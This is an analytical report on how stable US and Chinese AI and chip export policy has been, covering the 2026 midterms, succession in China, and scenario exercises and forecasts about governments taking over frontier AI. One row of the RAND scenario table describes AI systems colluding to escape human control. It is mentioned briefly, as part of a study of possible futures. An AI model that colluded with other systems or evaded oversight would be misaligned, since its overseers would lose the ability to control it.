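Chip policy was more stable than AI policy when Biden replaced Trump in 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the first Trump administration mostly restricted individual companies, such as Huawei. Biden kept those limits and added others that covered all of China.

On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have let 18 close partners buy advanced chips freely, capped the computing power that most other countries could import, and blocked almost all sales to China, Russia and North Korea. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce the rule.

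Trump also changed his own rules, sometimes within weeks. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. By July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying deliveries would resume (Caixin Global, 2025). In August officials approved the sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. The administration had also begun requiring licences for sales of chip design software to China, but it dropped that requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US companies.

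In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, this time in return for a 25% cut. The law forbids fees for export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials collect the money as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the legality of this arrangement as debatable, but the chipmakers have little reason to sue, since they could lose their licences if they won.

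Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May 2026 the administration had approved sales of 272,000 chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Even that policy may not last. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, in Financial Express, reports that Nvidia said in November it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, and Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland.

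Also in November, the Commerce Department formally cancelled the diffusion rule and replaced it with new limits on renting chips. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this limit notably low, since the diffusion rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. However, the new rule drops Biden's control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

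The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale infers from this that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. So agencies in one administration can favour different chip policies, much as ministries in Beijing disagreed over generative AI in 2023.

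### Counting the reversals

| Policy | Who adopted it, and when | When Trump reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI | Biden, October 2023 | January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Biden, January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Near-total ban on selling China chips as strong as the H200 | Biden, October 2022 | December 2025 |
| Licences for the H20 | Trump, April 2025 | July–August 2025 |
| Licences for chip design software | Trump, May 2025 | July 2025 |
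| No broad limits on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies | Trump, May 2025 | November 2026 |
| Hands-off approach to new models | Trump, January 2025 | June 2026 |

Three of these seven reversals undid a Biden policy, and four undid one of Trump's own. The H200 decision fits only loosely in the first group, because Trump had kept the ban for almost eleven months and changed his mind after intense lobbying by Huang. The tally also depends on what one counts, since excluding the software licences and the hands-off approach would leave three reversals of Biden's policies and two of Trump's own.

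Elections clearly make American policy less stable, but they explain less of the instability than the premise implies. Two of Trump's own rules lasted less than four months, and the chip limits stayed in place after the presidency changed parties in 2021.

The limits on Huawei have survived both changes of president, and so has the idea that the United States is in a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Biden's officials used that idea to justify cutting off China's supply of chips, while Trump's used it to justify deregulation and selling American technology as widely as possible.

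### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. In late November, WilmerHale put them at 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. Their Senate majority is five votes short of what most bills need to pass there. To override a veto, they would need at least 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Trump has said he will "become Mr. Veto" and later probably make deals, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

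Hearings are therefore likely to change sooner than the law. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and make officials and executives testify. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. In *AI After The Midterms* (2026), Jones Walker expects House Democrats to examine the voluntary reviews of new models. A subpoena could reveal the secret framework for those reviews. The committees could also ask about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

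The midterms may have influenced policy, since the rule on renting chips came out only 12 days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight and worldwide concern about chips reaching China. But the rule might have come without the election. Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive the same month, which drew attention to how well the company and the administration had followed the export limits, and Republicans were also pressing officials.

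Some of the Democrats' proposals would increase the government's power over AI companies. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, wants an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Others have suggested a federal charter for AI companies, like those banks have. If companies needed a charter to operate, officials could threaten to withdraw it. The new majority will probably restrain Trump, but a law like this would give him and later presidents more control than a president has now.

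### China's four periods

China's policy has also swung back and forth, and Xi was in charge the whole time. Singer and Sheehan divide it into four periods.

During the growth period, from 2017 to early 2020, the government aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The science ministry led the effort, and there were few rules. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, up from 11% a year earlier.

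During the crackdown, from 2020 to late 2022, officials took action against Alibaba and other internet companies, and the internet regulator became the most powerful agency in AI policy. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, Chinese companies dominated the market for facial recognition, and many in the Party thought China had largely caught up with the United States.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 started the catch-up period. It showed Chinese leaders that their country had fallen behind, just after the United States had cut off China's supply of the best chips. Economic growth had dropped to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The government softened its draft rules on generative AI, and the state planning agency, which gives growth more priority, gained influence while the internet regulator lost it.

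DeepSeek's success in early 2025 opened what Singer and Sheehan call the crossroads period. They argue that policy swings because China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. The economy used to push leaders in the same direction as technology, but now China's strong AI companies push them to tighten control while its weak economy pushes them to loosen it. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025.

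The explanation is plausible, but the three turning points so far are too few to test it. A healthy economy was also not enough to bring tighter control in the growth period, when the economy grew by about 6.5% a year. Since the paper appeared in July 2025, the government has tightened control over researchers, technology and companies leaving China, but developers at home can still mostly choose what to build.

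China has been more consistent about its aims, such as political control of content and self-sufficiency in chips. Sheehan told Transformer that the "AI+" plan closely matches how the Party imagined AI six years earlier, as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. Transformer found no concerted move by the government to centralise compute. Xi has had time to carry out such a long project, but he does not seem to have chosen to do so.

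### Succession in China

Continuity in China depends heavily on Xi, who is 73 and has no named heir. An American man of that age has roughly a one-in-six chance of dying within five years, though Xi's risk is probably lower because he has excellent doctors.

The next Party Congress is due in autumn 2027, and Xi may well take a fourth term as general secretary. Hu Jintao joined the Party's top committee ten years before becoming leader, and Xi joined five years before. If Xi planned to step down in 2032, a much younger politician would probably join the committee in 2027. The youngest member chosen in 2022, Ding Xuexiang, will be about 70 by 2032. Some analysts had seen Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party chief, as a possible future leader, but he is now under investigation.

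An authoritarian leader has reasons not to name an heir. Officials may start to obey the heir instead, and the heir gains if the leader leaves early. Mao's chosen successor, Lin Biao, died in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged coup plot. But without an heir, the leader's sudden death could start a struggle for power. China's constitution makes the vice-president the next president, but nobody automatically inherits the more powerful posts of general secretary and chairman of the military commission.

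Research suggests that the Party would probably survive Xi's death. In a 2016 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Its policies are less secure. In a 2005 paper, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, and found that economic growth changed significantly after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders. Growth is only a rough guide to policy, but the result makes sense because few people or institutions can stop a new autocrat from changing course.

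China's nuclear weapons programme continued through an extreme change of leadership. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his successor had arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies. By the end of 1978, Deng Xiaoping was the most powerful leader and had begun market reforms.

Xi has led China since 2012, so nobody can say how well its current AI policy would survive a succession. The United States will have a new president by January 2029, because Trump cannot serve a third term. China's policy may therefore be steadier than US policy for the next few years and then change more abruptly.

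### What turnover does to a central project

A new government can cancel its predecessor's projects. President George W. Bush started a programme in 2004 to return astronauts to the Moon, and President Obama proposed cancelling it in 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion. Congress kept the crew capsule and ordered a new rocket, so many of the same contractors stayed in work. A national AI project with data centres in many states could win similar support in Congress.

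A successor can also inherit a project and use it for different purposes. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb when Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945. He received a full briefing 13 days later, and within four months he had used two bombs. If a president brought the leading AI laboratories together to defend the country against cyberattacks, the next president could use the same researchers and models against political opponents.

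Limits on such a project might disappear much faster than the project itself. Trump ended Biden's reporting rules by signing an order. If a president promised by executive order never to use the project for domestic surveillance, the next president could revoke that promise on the first day and keep the data centres and model weights. A limit in a statute would be harder to remove, as long as the courts and Congress enforced it.

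The prospect of losing office can also make a government rush. The Biden administration, for example, published the diffusion rule in its last week and left enforcement to successors who did not want it. A government that wanted centralised control might rush to make a project irreversible before an election, leaving less time for safety and security. It might also hold back, because its opponents could soon control whatever it built. No government has yet handed over a central project for frontier AI, so we have no record of which effect is stronger. Xi does not risk losing an election, but he will be 79 in 2032 and could also decide that he is running out of time.

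## Scenario exercises, forecasts and expert opinion

To judge whether a government might take over frontier AI, researchers have written scenarios, run war games and interviewed experts. They have described several ways Washington or Beijing might take control but have published very few probabilities.

### RAND's scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, gave technologists, policymakers and scholars four scenarios to criticise. In one, private American companies stay in charge. In another, a consortium of governments, companies and universities leads. In a third, the US government seizes private companies' work, which no government does in the other scenarios. In the last, Huawei, Baidu and a state-backed laboratory in Beijing make a surprise breakthrough, helped by government money and shared computing resources.

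The experts agreed that China was very unlikely to produce a major advance, because the United States was better at encouraging private innovation. They thought China might do better at applying existing AI. China has not overtaken the United States since then, but its private companies have stayed close behind.

Two years later, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, looked at what might happen after somebody develops AGI. They drafted scenarios from existing research, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. In four of the eight scenarios, several actors develop AGI at about the same time. In the other four, a single actor is ahead.

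| Scenario with one leading actor | Who ends up in control | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The New '90s | The US government, working closely with American companies | AI helps attackers more than defenders, so officials take direct control; foreign developers are more than a year behind |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China | AGI suits authoritarian rule; unemployment and unrest weaken the United States |
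| The AGI Coup | AI systems | Companies deploy AI too hastily, and the systems work together to escape control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Nobody | China fears that it is falling behind for good and risks a war |

One government wins in only two of the eight scenarios, the United States in one and China in the other. Half of the scenarios have a single leader because the researchers filled in a grid with two rows, so that proportion is not evidence of how likely a single leader is. The researchers chose scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood, and state that the scenarios are "not meant to be predictions".

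In Authoritarian Advantage, China wins by using AI more widely than other countries and by selling surveillance technology and infrastructure abroad, rather than by building the strongest models. AGI also gives its leaders honest advice, which dictators have trouble getting from frightened subordinates. This last assumption is doubtful because Chinese developers have to train their models to give politically acceptable answers, and such models might tell leaders what they want to hear, just as officials do.

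### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his colleagues wrote a story about the next few years by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they started again many times until they found it plausible. The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, and has two endings.

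In the scenario, China centralises first. In mid-2026 its leader decides that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI and begins to nationalise AI research. Companies must start sharing information immediately, and over the following year the best researchers join a single group led by DeepCent. The group soon uses almost half of China's AI compute. More than 80% of new chips go to a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station.

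The US government moves more slowly. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The president has just considered nationalising the company, but his advisers warned that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He instead sends military and intelligence staff to improve its security. In one of the two endings, he uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to shut down five competitors' AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, and a committee of executives and officials runs the combined project.

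This merger works only because the competitors' chief executives agree to it in return for a place in the project. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the merger would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. They wrote this before Anthropic sued the government over much milder measures, and that lawsuit makes easy agreement look less likely.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

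| Prediction | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 | Estimates range from about 10% to 16% |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Most broad comparisons say six to nine months |
| The leading US company is three to nine months ahead of the others | The lead was nought to two months in early 2026 |
| The Pentagon begins to hire the leading company directly in late 2026 | It signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 and fell out with the company in 2026 |
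| China begins to merge its AI companies in mid-2026 | No known merger |
| Most of China's new chips go to one site | Officials divided Nvidia chips between competing companies |

The figure for the American lead comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group's estimates of China's compute and technical lag have been very accurate, but its prediction about what the Chinese government would do with that compute has not come true so far.

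China's AI companies are also making plans that would be hard to combine with a merger. Forkast reports that DeepSeek aims to file for a Shanghai listing in late 2026 and start trading in the second quarter of 2027. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that the country's latest five-year plan continues work on the national computing network, which is the closest match to the story. But officials can use such a network to allocate computing time without merging the companies that use it.

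Kokotajlo and colleagues may also have been wrong about what would cause a merger. In their scenario, China's leader distrusts software companies and makes a serious effort on AI only in 2026. Johnson (2025) points out that Chinese local governments began AGI pilot projects in 2020 and that Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. If the leadership already cared about AGI and still left the companies separate, it may need a much stronger reason to merge them, such as a war or a sudden American breakthrough.

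But it is too early to rule out the prediction. The AI Futures Project found that measurable AI progress in 2025 was only about 65% as fast as in the story. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, about 15 months before the merger was supposed to begin. At 65% of the predicted speed, the same progress would take about 23 months, so it would be about March 2027 before AI reached the level that alarms China's leader in the story. Faster progress in 2026 would bring that date forward. Outsiders might also not notice the first stage of the merger, which involves only sharing information.

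AI Futures Project has since changed how it depicts the American industry. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind. This would make centralisation harder, because the government could no longer take over most of the frontier by working with one company.

The detail in a scenario like *AI 2027* can make it seem more likely than it is, even though each added event makes the whole scenario less probable. If a scenario depends on six political decisions, and each has a 70% chance of going as described once the earlier ones have, the chance that all six do is about 12%.

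### War games

A war game shows how people react to a crisis chosen by its organisers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. The players advised the US president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it called AGI, and asked for direct government support.

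RAND's Rich Girven writes that these exercises last two hours each and that the team has run 52 of them, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in total. That is about 13 players per exercise, so the six runs of Two Moonshots probably had about 80 players in total.

The players often wanted to help American AI companies by investing in them, relaxing energy rules or giving them access to sensitive government data. They also wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and the companies. RAND's list of main recommendations does not include nationalisation. The players disagreed most about China. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively, even if this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some of the American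 lead in return for an agreement with China.

The players' recommendations therefore depended heavily on what they believed about AGI before the game. The exercise also cannot show whether China would start such a programme, because RAND wrote that into the scenario. It does suggest that American officials would have many options short of a takeover and might try those first, particularly if a company asked for their help.

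In another game, Intelligence Rising, players act as leaders of governments and AI companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years. They found that races between players made the simulated world less stable, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. The reviewers had run the games themselves, so they may have noticed the patterns they expected.

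### Predictions and recommendations

Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of a US government AI project by 2027 or 2028 is still the best-known forecast of a takeover. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) compares the main predictions in his essays with the evidence from mid-2026. It rates three as on track and one, that open models would fall behind, as clearly wrong. It treats the government project as an open question.

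Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that a government project might be better but did not seem "super likely". Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that AI companies could face nationalisation if they took away white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, expected "soft nationalisation", in which the government gradually gains control through regulation, contracts and oversight while the companies stay private. So far, the events of 2026 fit their prediction better than Aschenbrenner's.

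Altman and Karp both have a lot of money and influence at stake. Altman would lose much of his power in a government takeover. Karp's company, Palantir, sells software to the military, so his warning is also an argument for what it already does. Chinese executives rarely discuss the possibility in public, but this is weak evidence about what they expect, since Jack Ma's experience showed how risky it can be to criticise the government.

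Other people recommend what governments should do rather than predict what they will do. The journalist Spencer Ackerman and the economists Baig and Annett have called for nationalisation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes it. Congress has not created the AGI programme that its advisory commission on China recommended two years ago. Official recommendations are therefore a poor guide to what will happen, though they could become important in a crisis, when politicians look for an existing plan.

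### Forecasts and surveys

There seems to be no good public forecast of how likely the Chinese government is to take over or merge the country's leading AI developers, and good forecasts for the United States are scarce. A useful forecast would need a precise question, a deadline and a large group of forecasters with a good track record.

The large expert surveys are mostly about technology. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047. More than half of the researchers also thought that authoritarian control through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, but they were rating their concern, not how likely they thought it was. The survey is also old for such a fast-moving field.

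Even experienced forecasters make large errors about AI over short periods. The AI Futures Project notes that participants in a 2025 survey overestimated progress on a major coding test and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Political decisions are probably harder to predict, because forecasters can't extrapolate from a trend to tell when a president or general secretary will change his mind.

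The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as the forecasters' skill. Suppose somebody had asked in 2025 whether a government would "take control" of a leading AI developer by December 2026. The answer would now depend on what this meant:

| Meaning of "control" | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The national government owns some shares in a leading developer | No | Yes, in DeepSeek |
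| It can keep a new model off the market at home | Yes, at least for a few weeks, through export controls | Yes, by refusing to register it |
| It holds most of the votes in a leading developer | No | No |
| It has merged the leading developers into one project | No | No known case |

A forecaster could therefore have given a probability near 100% or near zero without disagreeing with anyone about the facts.

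Forecasts of a full merger also depend on how likely forecasters think an AI emergency is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 40% chance of merging its AI companies if there is an emergency before 2030, and a 3% chance if there isn't. Someone who thinks an emergency has a 10% chance should then put the chance of a merger at about 7%. Someone who thinks it has a 60% chance should put it at about 25%, even though the two agree about how the government would behave.
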